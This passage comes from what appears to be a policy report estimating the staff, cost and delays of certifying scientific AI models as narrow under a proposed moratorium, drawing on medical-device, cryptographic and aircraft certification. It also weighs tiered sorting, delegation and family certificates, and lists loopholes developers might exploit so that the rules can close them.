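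The congestion began when the EU replaced its device laws and manufacturers needed new certificates for products they were already selling. A moratorium could create a similar surge. The EU later postponed the deadlines, which spread the work over more years. Even so, at the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 notified bodies for medical devices said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving all their products to the new system.

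A shortage of assessors no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Of the 52 notified bodies, 48 were accepting new clients, and 48 said that manufacturers asked to submit their technical files late. Only 14 reported that more than half of the files they received were complete. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* summarises a February 2025 survey that attributed 58% of the total time to manufacturers and 42% to notified bodies. About 90% of the clients were small or medium-sized companies, which may have few people to prepare a file. University laboratories, which build most biology models, would have the same problem.

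RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that the cumulative total grew by 45% in 2025, after doubling in 2024. The output of the notified bodies in that survey was fairly steady, at 5,565 certificates in 2024 and 5,161 in 2025, a fall of 7%. The growth rate dropped mainly because the total had become larger, so it can make the trend look worse than it is.

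The EU has now set maximum times for the notified bodies' own work. I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days for the application and contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the technical file and 20 for the decision. If the steps run one after another, they total 260 days, well below the present 13 to 18 months, but the limits don't shorten the time manufacturers take to respond.

### Validation of cryptographic modules

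The US government also requires federal agencies to use validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts their data. Accredited private laboratories test each module, and US and Canadian government reviewers check the laboratory's report before the module gets a certificate. Adding laboratories can shorten the testing, but it also means reports reach the government reviewers faster. Companies have at times waited a year or more for that final check. To reduce the queue, the programme has issued interim validations, which expire sooner than full ones.

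The MIRI draft would create a similar bottleneck if both American and Chinese inspectors had to sign every certificate. Accrediting universities and private testers would help with elicitation, but two small groups of officials would still have to read the results. If each group could sign 200 certificates a year, the system could issue at most 200, however many laboratories did the testing.

### Yearly totals

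The labour for a year's certificates is:

person-years = models × person-days per review ÷ 220

Reviewing 800 models would take about 73, 218 or 727 person-years, depending on the depth of review. The table applies the same formula to the estimated caseloads. The figures in brackets are the years that all 98 existing testers would need to clear one year's applications if they did nothing else. The computing column uses the central elicitation budgets from the earlier cost estimates. The lower figure applies if no model has language, and the higher figure applies if all of them do.

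| Models a year | Computing | Light | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (all, high) | $36–147 million | 1,364 (14) | 4,091 (42) | 13,636 (139) |
| 3,000 (all, central) | $7–29 million | 273 (2.8) | 818 (8.3) | 2,727 (28) |
| 1,200 (all, low) | $3–12 million | 109 (1.1) | 327 (3.3) | 1,091 (11) |
| 800 (illustration) | $2–8 million | 73 (0.7) | 218 (2.2) | 727 (7.4) |
| 300 (above 10^22, high) | $1–3 million | 27 (0.3) | 82 (0.8) | 273 (2.8) |
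| 60 (above 10^22, central) | $0.2–0.7 million | 5.5 (0.06) | 16 (0.2) | 55 (0.6) |
| 5 (above 10^24, central) | $0.05–0.09 million | 0.5 (under 0.01) | 1.4 (0.01) | 4.5 (0.05) |

If only one tester in ten could review scientific models, every time in brackets would be ten times as long. The table also omits the work of building test suites. If six fields each needed a new 500 person-day suite every two years, that would add about 7 person-years of work annually. This would add little to the work of reviewing 3,000 models, but more than 40% to the work of doing medium reviews of 60 models.

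The totals depend most on which models need a certificate. Exempting models below 10^22 FLOP cuts the central caseload by a factor of 50. Uncertainty about how many scientific models exist accounts for a factor of about 12 between the low and high cases, and the depth of review accounts for a factor of ten. AI assistance could reduce the labour by a factor of about three at most. Computing matters least. At $1,000 per person-day, medium reviews of 3,000 models would cost $180 million in labour and at most $29 million in computing.

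### Whether every model can be tested

The 98 existing testers could not test every scientific model at any depth of review. Even in the low case with light reviews, one year's applications would take all of them more than a year.

A large, established regulator might be able to test every model. Light reviews of 3,000 models would take 60,000 person-days a year, compared with about 54,000 for FDA's 510(k) reviews. With FDA's ratio of total staff to review work, the certifying body would need nearly 1,400 people for light reviews and about 4,100 for medium ones. In the high case, it would need about 6,800 people even for light reviews, more than the 6,198 full-time staff of all the European notified bodies combined.

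Building such an organisation would take years. Suppose the body starts with ten qualified reviewers and doubles their number every year. It could complete more than 3,000 light reviews a year only from the sixth year. By then, developers would have submitted 15,000 applications and the body would have reviewed about 3,400, leaving a queue of 11,600. Doubling every year is optimistic. FDA planned to hire 83 people under its fee agreement in fiscal year 2025 but hired 79 because of a government-wide hiring freeze.

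Case-by-case testing looks feasible for models above 10^22 FLOP. Ten qualified reviewers could complete about 36 medium reviews a year, which is too few for 60 applications. Twenty could complete 73 and would run at about 82% of capacity. Including the people who build the test suites, manage the computing and answer questions, the organisation might need about 80 staff, somewhat fewer than the UK AI Security Institute has. The high case of 300 models would need about 100 reviewers to stay near 80% of capacity, and about 400 staff in all. That would be difficult at the start of a moratorium, but two large governments could manage it after several years.

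Specialisation could still cause long waits. If only three reviewers understood weather models and one left, applicants in that field would wait even though the body as a whole had spare capacity.

Existing testers could review all five models above 10^24 FLOP in the central case at full depth. This would take 4.5 person-years, less than half of what ten qualified reviewers can supply. Reviewing twenty such models would take 18 person-years and require some hiring. A false pass could do the most harm in this group, so spending 200 person-days on each model is easier to justify.

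### What delay costs research

A scientific model can become outdated while its developer waits for a certificate. Suppose a laboratory retrains its protein model every 12 months to include new data. Without certification, the newest version that scientists can use is on average six months old. If each certificate takes five months, the average age rises to 11 months. If it takes 15 months, as much of European device certification does, the average age is 21 months, and the laboratory has always trained a newer version by the time the certificate arrives.

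Frequent retraining also lengthens the queue, because each version needs its own review. Some laboratories would withdraw an application when they finished a better version, wasting the work reviewers had already done. Others would retrain less often, so their models would lack the latest data. A certifying body could let laboratories swap in a newer version during review, but the testers might then have to repeat much of the elicitation.

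The cost to a research group can rival the cost of the review. Take a group of four researchers who cost $150,000 a year each, and assume that a quarter of their work can't proceed without the new model:

- five-month wait: $600,000 × 5/12 × 0.25 = $62,500;
- 15-month wait: $600,000 × 15/12 × 0.25 = $187,500.

The first figure roughly equals the cost of staff time in a medium review, and the second is three times as much. Neither includes losses to people outside the group, such as those who would have received better storm warnings from a new weather model. The true cost could also be lower, because researchers can often use an older model or turn to another project. But a 15-month wait takes up more than 40% of a three-year grant, and a doctoral student can't postpone a thesis indefinitely.

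Almost all of this burden falls on developers whose models are narrow. In the earlier illustration, 980 of 1,000 applicants were honest and would wait as long as the other 20. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that avoiding a catastrophe justifies slower science. That argument is strong for large models that might have general abilities, but much weaker for a small model that takes only wind speeds as input.

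### Fees and higher thresholds

An economist might object that queues form only when a service is too cheap. If the certifying body charged what a review costs, the fees would pay for more reviewers and discourage frivolous applications, and the supply of reviews would eventually match demand.

Charging a fee that covers the review could work for very large models. A deep review costs about $209,000 including computing, or 30% of the $700,000 cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at the optimistic chip speed. For smaller models, the fee would exceed the cost of the research. A medium review at the lower threshold would cost $63,000 for a model that took $7,000 to train. Even a light review would cost about $22,000, nearly 300 times the $77 of computing used to train the DNA model DNABERT. Such a fee would shorten the queue mainly because university laboratories would stop building new models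 or stop declaring them. A subsidy would keep those laboratories in the system, but their applications would return to the queue.

FDA uses fees to fund its programme and doesn't adjust them to the length of the queue. The Federal Register (2025) explains that the agency calculates each fee from a yearly revenue total, which is $366 million for fiscal year 2026 before inflation. In return for the fees, FDA commits to goals for review times. The latest draft agreement would lower the goal for total 510(k) time from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, as MedTech Dive reports, even though the actual average is well above both figures. Even with more money, hiring and training staff takes time, and in a field with ten qualified reviewers, higher fees would at first mostly raise their salaries.

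A small upfront fee might be more useful than charging applicants the full cost. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* describes a proposed FDA fee for initial requests for advice, which companies could later deduct from certain application fees. A certifying body could take a similar deposit and credit it to applicants who submit a complete file. That might deter companies from describing a general model as scientific just to see whether inspectors agree, although a few thousand dollars would not stop a company that had spent millions on training.

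Raising the threshold works faster than charging fees because it removes applications immediately. Exempting small scientific models would also reduce safety very little under the MIRI draft, which already lets developers train small general models without approval. Testing every small protein model for narrowness would matter only under a stricter moratorium that also banned small general models.

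Better training methods, however, push the threshold down. If the lower threshold had to fall to 10^21 FLOP, medium reviews of the roughly 700 models above it each year would take about 190 person-years, nearly twice what all 98 existing testers could supply.

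## Sorting models into tiers

If a certifying body sorted models with a cheap first check, it could process the central caseload of 3,000 scientific models a year for about $24 million, compared with about $189 million for a medium review of every model. It would save this money by certifying most models without testing them, so the risk depends on how often the first check puts a general model in the lowest tier.

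### How a tiered system would work

Every developer would fill in the same form, describing the training data, the network's design, the training compute, any existing model the developer started from, and the finished model's inputs and outputs. A reviewer using software would spend about a day checking the form against the code and data, then assign the model to one of three tiers.

In the lowest tier, the developer signs a declaration that the form is accurate and promises to report later changes, such as a new text interface. The certifying body issues the certificate without testing the model. Models in the middle tier get a short test, which the calculations below treat as a light review of 20 person-days. Models in the top tier get the full tests, treated as a medium review of 60 person-days. If a short test reveals unexpected abilities, the model moves up to the top tier.

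The expected cost per model, E, is:

E = k + s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃

Here k is the cost of the first check, each s is the share of models in a tier, and each c is the cost of handling one model in that tier. Suppose the check costs $1,000, a declaration $500, a light review $23,000 and a medium review $63,000, with computing for a model without language included. If 80% of models go to the lowest tier, 15% to the middle and 5% to the top, then:

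- cost: 1,000 + 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 23,000 + 0.05 × 63,000 = $8,000;
- labour: 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.4 person-days.

For 3,000 models a year, the labour comes to about 101 person-years, slightly more than the 98 existing testers could supply. Giving all 3,000 a medium review would take 818 person-years.

The shares in this example are assumptions, and total labour is sensitive to them. If another 10% of all models went to the middle tier instead of the lowest, labour would rise by 1.95 person-days per model, or 26%. Halving the time for the first check would save only half a person-day per model. A second day of checking would therefore reduce total labour if it let reviewers move more than about 5% of all models from the middle tier to the lowest. If one short test in ten moved a model up to full tests, average labour would rise by 0.9 person-days per model.

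### The Global Risk Index

The closest real example is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method in six steps:

1. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and the design of viral vectors.
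2. It searched for tools and found 890 in the literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches, 1,131 in all.
3. It shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 of them.
4. It mapped where and when developers had released the tools, and which steps towards a biological weapon they might help with.
5. It assessed each of the 57 for capabilities that someone could misuse, and for how mature and available it was.
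6. It combined these assessments into one score.

The team rated 13 of the 57 red, meaning it recommended action, and 15 amber. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give the number of tools found as 1,107, a difference too small to matter here.

The team never scored the other 1,074 tools, so the index can't show how many of them are dangerous. Nobody can extrapolate from the 57 it did score, because it chose them partly to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. If the 310 unscored tools on the shortlist had the same 23% share of red ratings, there would be about 71 more. The true number could be much lower if the team picked the most worrying tool of each kind, or higher if it left out close relatives of red tools for variety. The *International AI Safety Report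 2026* describes the result as 23% of the "highest-performing tools", which a reader could easily mistake for a rate among all leading tools.

Zakaria doesn't give the number of staff or how long the work took. If each score took five person-days, the 57 scores would have taken 285, and scoring all 1,131 tools would have taken about 26 person-years. The scores seem to come from desk research, because Zakaria recommends evaluating the priority tools in greater depth as a next step. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues consider risk assessments that draw on the literature and on interested parties an effective and feasible alternative to testing specialised tools directly. Their argument supports using documents for a first check, though it concerns biological risk.

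The index also rates models on their potential for misuse, not their narrowness, so a certifying body couldn't use its colours as tiers. For example, a program that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity might deserve a red rating and still be entirely narrow.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The index doesn't name the 57 tools, which *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets as a precaution against misuse. A certifying body would have to tell each developer its tier and probably the reason, which would gradually reveal the sorting rule.

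RAND is now building a permanent version of the index. According to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND will eventually search the web automatically for new tools and use a specialised language model to analyse their technical descriptions and help prioritise them for expert review. It will publish summaries and give governments more detailed assessments.

This would be much like the first check in a tiered system, and would also depend on what developers choose to write. Epoch AI kept doubtful papers in the first screening for its biology database because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an extra one. A certifying body could send every doubtful model to the middle tier for the same reason.

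RAND also plans a calculator in which developers enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, and get an estimate of the risk. RAND says the calculator won't function as a safety certificate. That limit is sensible, because a developer could change one answer at a time until the score fell. This does little harm in a voluntary tool, where the developer gains nothing from a low score. If a low score brought an exemption, applicants could use the calculator to find exactly where the line was.

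### Sorting rules and how to evade them

**Training compute** is the easiest criterion to apply. In biology it is a poor guide to capability, which depends more on data, and Epoch AI adds that compute may matter even less for misuse. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that compute thresholds may fail to identify high-risk tools. Compute is a better guide to narrowness, because a very small training run can't teach a model enough to work in several fields. A large run is weaker evidence of breadth, because the developer may have trained the model only on proteins.

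ESM3, the large protein model, shows how easily a reviewer could apply the rule wrongly. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, state that its smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. The usual shortcut gives a very different answer:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

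The published figure is about 165 times as high, and it fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better. The small version, which anyone can download, would therefore probably fall below the MIRI draft's lower threshold, while the largest would be close to the threshold for a ban. But Qureshi and colleagues say all three sizes have the same core functionality.

A developer could also stay under a compute threshold by training in stages, because the MIRI draft treats each later round of fine-tuning as a new run. Five rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would total 4.5 × 10^22, more than four times the threshold, without any single round reaching it. Counting all the compute that went into a model, as Aguirre proposes, would prevent this.

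**Training data** are better evidence of what a model has learned. But a rule needs a limit on how much general text a scientific dataset may contain, and a percentage is a poor way to set it. If the limit were 1%, a developer with a dataset as large as Evo 2's (about nine trillion base pairs) could add about 90 billion tokens of English and still qualify. That is enough to train a language model with more than four billion parameters, by the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. A fixed limit on the number of tokens would prevent this if reviewers could find the text.

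Training data are also a poor guide to what a model could learn later. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A model trained without English text could likewise learn some English later, although learning a whole new field would presumably take much more data than 110 genomes.

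**Architecture**, the design of the network, is a poor way to sort models because transformers underlie both chatbots and many protein models. A rule that sent every transformer for full testing would include many narrow models, and if other designs were exempt, the developer of a disguised general model would use one of those. Architecture is more useful where it strictly limits what a model can output. A network that produces a single number, such as how tightly a drug binds to a protein, can't write an essay unless somebody replaces its final layer.

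The European Union's guidelines on the AI Act treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate **language**. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 escapes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models because it doesn't use human language. They call this a blind spot because they worry that ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon. For a certifying body concerned only with narrowness, though, the guidelines seem to classify ESM3 correctly.

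The EU's texts are inconsistent on this, however. A recital of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels), should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 would meet that description. Qureshi and colleagues also point out that ESM3 can do many protein tasks with little retraining. A regulator would have to decide whether a model that is versatile within one field counts as narrow, and write the answer into the form.

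A rule about language is easy to evade if it covers only a model's outputs. A developer could train a network on both ordinary text and proteins, then release it with an interface that accepts and returns only amino-acid letters. The model would appear on the form as a protein model, and someone would have to read the training data or attach a different interface to discover that it had also been trained on text.

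**Tool use** raises a different difficulty, because a narrow model can become part of a general system without changing. Chan and colleagues report that software which lets a model plan and call other programs can make the system more capable than the model alone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects people to ask biological questions of AI agents that will call on a suite of narrow tools. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents and biological tools focuses on the same combination.

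In such a system the general ability comes from the agent. It makes little sense to refuse a protein model a certificate because a chatbot can operate it, since a chatbot can operate almost any software. A sorting rule should place the applicant's model in the top tier if the model itself chooses and calls tools. A developer could avoid that rule by submitting the model and the agent software separately, so the application form would have to cover everything the developer plans to release together.

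**Openness of weights**, meaning whether anyone can download the trained model, matters because a regulator can't recall a downloaded model or stop people from fine-tuning it. But openness doesn't indicate whether a model is narrow, and it doesn't predict danger well either, since Chan and colleagues report that the Global Risk Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's biology database have open weights. If the same share of 3,000 scientific models went to the top tier for that reason alone, their medium reviews would take 188 person-years. Developers could also avoid the top tier by keeping a model private until it was certified and then publishing it.

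A certifying body would probably combine several of these rules and allow a model into the lowest tier only if it passed all of them. Suppose there are five rules, each of which catches 30% of the models that aren't narrow and wrongly flags 5% of those that are. If their errors are independent:

- non-narrow models caught: 1 − 0.70^5 ≈ 83%;
- narrow models flagged: 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

Five weak rules can therefore make a reasonably good check, but nearly a quarter of honest applicants would face extra tests. The rules' errors wouldn't be independent if a developer had designed a model to pass all five.

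### What the first check misses

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 models are not narrow and that the first check misses 20% of those. Of the ten non-narrow models, two receive certificates without a full test. If the full test catches 90% of non-narrow models, it passes an average of 0.8 of the other eight, bringing the total to 2.8 false passes. Giving every model the full test would produce an average of one, so sorting adds 1.8 false passes per 1,000 applications.

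A stricter first check would miss fewer models that aren't narrow but send more of the narrow ones for testing. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 models, assuming for simplicity that every flagged model gets a medium review. The checks flag an assumed 5%, 20% or 50% of narrow models, and the tests wrongly fail 5% of the narrow models they examine.

| First check | Non-narrow models never tested | Full tests | All false passes | Mistaken refusals | Person-years of testing |
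|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (misses 40%) | 4 | 56 | 4.6 | 2 | 15 |
| Moderate (misses 20%) | 2 | 206 | 2.8 | 10 | 56 |
| Strict (misses 5%) | 0.5 | 505 | 1.5 | 25 | 138 |
| None: every model tested | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 50 | 273 |

Preventing each additional false pass costs more as the check gets stricter. Moving from the lenient check to the moderate one takes about 84 extra tests, or $5 million, per false pass prevented. Moving from moderate to strict takes about 220, or $14 million, and moving from strict to testing everything takes about 1,100, or $69 million.

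Whether $14 million is too much depends on what the missed model could do. Missing a small general model adds almost no risk under the MIRI draft, which lets anyone train one, but missing a model close to 10^24 FLOP could matter a great deal. A sensible body would check larger models more strictly, and would probably send everything near the upper threshold straight to the top tier.

Tiers also protect honest developers from mistaken refusals. Testing every model leads to 50 such refusals, while the moderate check leads to ten, because 792 of the 990 narrow models skip the test they could wrongly fail. About 42% of refusals are correct with the moderate check, compared with 15% when the body tests every model.

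The weakest assumption in these figures is that the check misses the same share of every kind of non-narrow model. Some applicants will have fine-tuned a chatbot on chemistry and believe it is narrow, and the form will catch most of these models. Others will have studied the rules and disguised their models to pass. If five of the ten non-narrow models are disguised, and the check misses 80% of those but only 20% of the rest, five non-narrow models will go untested instead of two.

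The certifying body wouldn't notice a general model wrongly placed in the lowest tier, because it doesn't test models there unless it makes random checks. It could also estimate its miss rate by having a separate team submit invented applications for models known to be general. If reviewers put 10 of 50 such applications in the lowest tier, the true miss rate for disguises of that kind would probably be between 10% and 34%. This would be cheap, but a developer with a lot of money at stake might devise better disguises than the team did.

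### Letting developers or private firms do the work

Even a tiered system needs about 100 person-years of review. A certifying body could do less of this work itself by delegating reviews to accredited firms, or to the developer's employees acting for the certifier.

Aircraft certification in the United States shows how delegation to a developer can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and Boeing had a large unit of them when it developed the 737 MAX. The new aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system, which attracted less scrutiny than a new one would have. In 2016 Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and several of the FAA's certification engineers later told government investigators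 they hadn't known about the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2020 a U.S. House committee concluded that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information.

Part of this failure was a sorting error. Officials relied on a judgement about an early, weaker version of MCAS, and nobody made them revisit it when the system changed. The same could happen if officials put a protein model in the lowest tier and its developer later added text to the training data.

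Defenders of delegation can reply that commercial flying became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and that no agency could hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. Congress partly agreed, and the law it passed in December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees could act for it. The law also restricted delegation of critical new design features until the FAA had reviewed the assumptions behind them.

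In the tiered example, delegating light reviews to accredited firms would save the certifying body substantial expert time. The middle tier holds 450 of the 3,000 models, and their light reviews take 9,000 person-days. If the firms did these reviews and the certifying body spent three person-days checking each report, its own work on them would fall to 1,350 person-days. The 7,650 person-days saved would be enough for 127 medium reviews of harder cases. However, total labour would rise from 20 to 23 person-days per model, and if the firms hired from the same small pool of testers, fewer people would be left to do the harder reviews. Delegation would add capacity only if it brought in people who wouldn't work for the certifying body, such as university scientists who can spare a few weeks a year.

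The developer's own staff are the largest group of this kind, and they work faster than outsiders because they already know the code. Boeing could at least place its certification staff in a separate unit, but a university group of four people has nobody who is independent of the project. GovAI considers self-regulation less likely to succeed for biological tools because research groups in many countries build them.

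Accredited firms are more independent, but they compete for customers, and a developer will prefer a firm with a reputation for passing models. The certifying body could remove the incentive to be lenient by choosing the firm itself and paying it from a common fund. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would also have to trust firms the other had accredited, or pay for a second review.

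The first check is the worst part of the process to delegate, because a developer gains most from a mistake at that stage and no later test would reveal it. Doing this check in-house also takes little staff time. At one person-day per model, the certifying body's own staff would need about 14 person-years to check all 3,000 applications.

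## Certifying families of models

A family certificate covers a base model and specified models derived from it. The certifying body tests the base once. A laboratory that fine-tunes the base can then certify its version without another full test by showing that it kept to the certificate's terms. This saves the most work when many laboratories build on the same few models.

### How many tests this would remove

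In Epoch AI's biology database, 253 of the 1,196 models are fine-tuned versions of an existing model. The most common base is ESM-2, with 58 derivatives. ProtBERT, another protein language model, has 15, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 have seven each.

| Bases with a family certificate | Derivatives | Full tests removed | Share of all 1,196 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 58 | 57 | 4.8% |
| ESM-2, ProtBERT, AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 | 87 | 83 | 6.9% |
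| Every base | 253 | Fewer than 253 | At most 21% |

The first two rows include one test for each base model. The real reduction could be smaller, because Epoch AI's figure for ESM-2 combines versions of different sizes. If the certifying body had to test six sizes separately, certifying by family would remove 52 tests instead of 57. In every case, about four in five models (943 of 1,196) would be unaffected, because their developers trained them from scratch.

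If checking a derivative against the terms takes two person-days, the certifying body would save 58 person-days on each medium review it avoided. If the same share of derivatives holds across all sciences, the central caseload of 3,000 models would include about 635 derivatives. The total saving would then be 167 of the 818 person-years, before subtracting the work of testing the bases. The remaining 651 person-years are still more than six times what the 98 existing testers could supply. Under the tiered system, where the average model takes only 7.4 person-days, the saving would be about 16 of 101 person-years.

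Family certificates would save even less review time under the MIRI draft, since most fine-tuning stays below 10^22 FLOP and needs no approval. They would be more useful under Aguirre's accounting, which counts the base model's compute and could add about 14 derivatives of ESM-2 to the yearly caseload. Medium reviews of all 14 would take 840 person-days. A deep review of the base model and 14 short checks would take 228 person-days in the first year and 28 in each later year.

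The saving could also be much larger if a law covered the fine-tuned models that laboratories never publish. Nobody could review all of those separately, but their developers could file a declaration that they had followed the terms of a family certificate.

### What the certificate must fix

The certificate has to identify the base model by its weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, because a developer could release a more capable model under the same name. The certifying body could record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A derivative has different weights, and therefore a different hash, so its developer would also have to supply the training code and logs to show that it started from the certified base.

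The second term is a limit on further training. The MIRI draft's general limit of 10^23 FLOP is far too high for this purpose, since it is up to ten times the compute used to train the largest ESM-2 model. A better limit is the amount of compute that testers used for elicitation, because they have no evidence about what the base can do after more training than that. If the base was trained with 10^22 FLOP and testers used 10% of that for elicitation, the limit would be 10^21 FLOP, or 280 H100-hours. It should apply to the total compute of all training after the base, so that a laboratory can't evade it by training in stages.

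Even within that limit, the choice of data matters. By the usual approximation, 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model with 15 billion parameters on about 11 billion tokens. If those tokens are protein sequences, the model probably stays in its field, but if they are English text or computer code, it may learn some of another field. The certificate should therefore list the kinds of data a laboratory may use. Further training can also restore abilities that a developer removed from a base model, so a certificate that depends on that removal shouldn't extend automatically to derivatives.

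Finally, the certificate must list the tools and language models that a developer may attach. A laboratory could leave every weight in a protein model unchanged and train a small network to pass the protein model's internal calculations to a language model. The combined system could answer questions in English about far more than proteins. The Frontier Model Forum warns that joining AI agents to biological tools may create capabilities that aren't apparent when testers evaluate either one alone. Testing the base model alone is therefore poor evidence of what a combined system can do, and any attachment that isn't on the list should require a new application.

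### Clearance by similarity in medicine

The 510(k) route for medical devices in the United States has long relied on a similar idea. A company compares its device to an earlier one, called a predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market because it was similar to an older device, so the last independent evidence of safety can be several generations back.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied what happens when the predicate is faulty. They examined all 156 devices cleared through this route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. FDA uses that class when a fault is likely to cause serious harm or death. They could trace predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Companies had also used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones.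 Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have such a recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

A companion study covered a wider range of predicates. MedTech Dive reports that new devices were 81% more likely than average to be recalled if their predicates had three or more ongoing recalls. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because there had been more time to find the predicates' faults.

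These findings don't prove that the faults were inherited, because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others and matching may not remove all of that difference. Dubin, Simon and colleagues examined 28,556 devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021) and found that those with full premarket approval, a much stricter review, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, probably because the FDA reserves the stricter review for riskier products. Recalls also measure faults in use, whereas a certificate of narrowness concerns what a model can do.

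The certifying body would test a family's base model thoroughly, whereas some device predicates have hardly any public evidence behind them, so family certificates look safer than the device system in this respect. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, and found no published clinical data in FDA's summaries for any of them. One, Mersilene Mesh, was on sale before the present system began in 1976 and has 183 descendants. However, a fine-tuned model starts with its base's weights, while a new device only resembles its predicate, so a fault in the base is more likely to pass to the derivative.

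Small differences can also add up over successive clearances, which researchers call predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. They found a network of 50 devices in 15 of FDA's product categories, including those for operating tables and gauze sponges. Similarly, more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from devices without AI, according to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). Lefkovich and Rothenberg think that laboratory tests contain the risk in most cases, but they describe a metal-on-metal hip implant for which the tests did not. Its maker combined three features from different predicates, sold the implant without a clinical trial of the combination, and later had to recall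 it because it shed particles.

A certifying body could prevent both problems with simple rules. Each derivative should have only one certified base, so that a laboratory can't merge two models and claim that the tests of each cover the result. The body should also compare every derivative with the base it tested, however many versions lie between them. If the body withdraws a base's certificate, new derivatives should not be able to rely on that certificate.

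### Approving changes in advance

Fixing the base weights doesn't help a laboratory that retrains its protein model from scratch every year, because each training run produces new weights. The FDA's system for planned changes is a closer precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. AI devices are expected to change, so a law passed in December 2022 lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in their original application and get approval for the future changes it specifies.

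FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides such a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

FDA recommends that a company include in its plan only a few specific changes whose effects it can test. Retraining on new data of the same type can qualify, but the device must keep its intended use. If the company departs from the plan, or the new version fails the criteria, the company will probably need to submit a new application. Another company that later uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version that FDA cleared before any planned changes. This limits drift, although an updated version can become a predicate once FDA has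 cleared it separately.

The developers of Fibresolve, an AI program that helps diagnose a lung disease, have used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated program had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

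The university group with the protein model could similarly promise to retrain it once a year on the latest protein structures, without changing the network's design or the kinds of input and output. The certifying body would then rerun the fixed suite, for about $2,400 in computing, and extend the certificate if the model passed. Scientists could use the new version within days or weeks instead of waiting about five months for another medium review.

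Few device makers have used this option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found authorised plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, FDA would have authorised only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 combined, so the researchers probably used different lists of devices or different definitions of a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found the process accessible to companies with different levels of experience but couldn't identify what kept other companies from using it.

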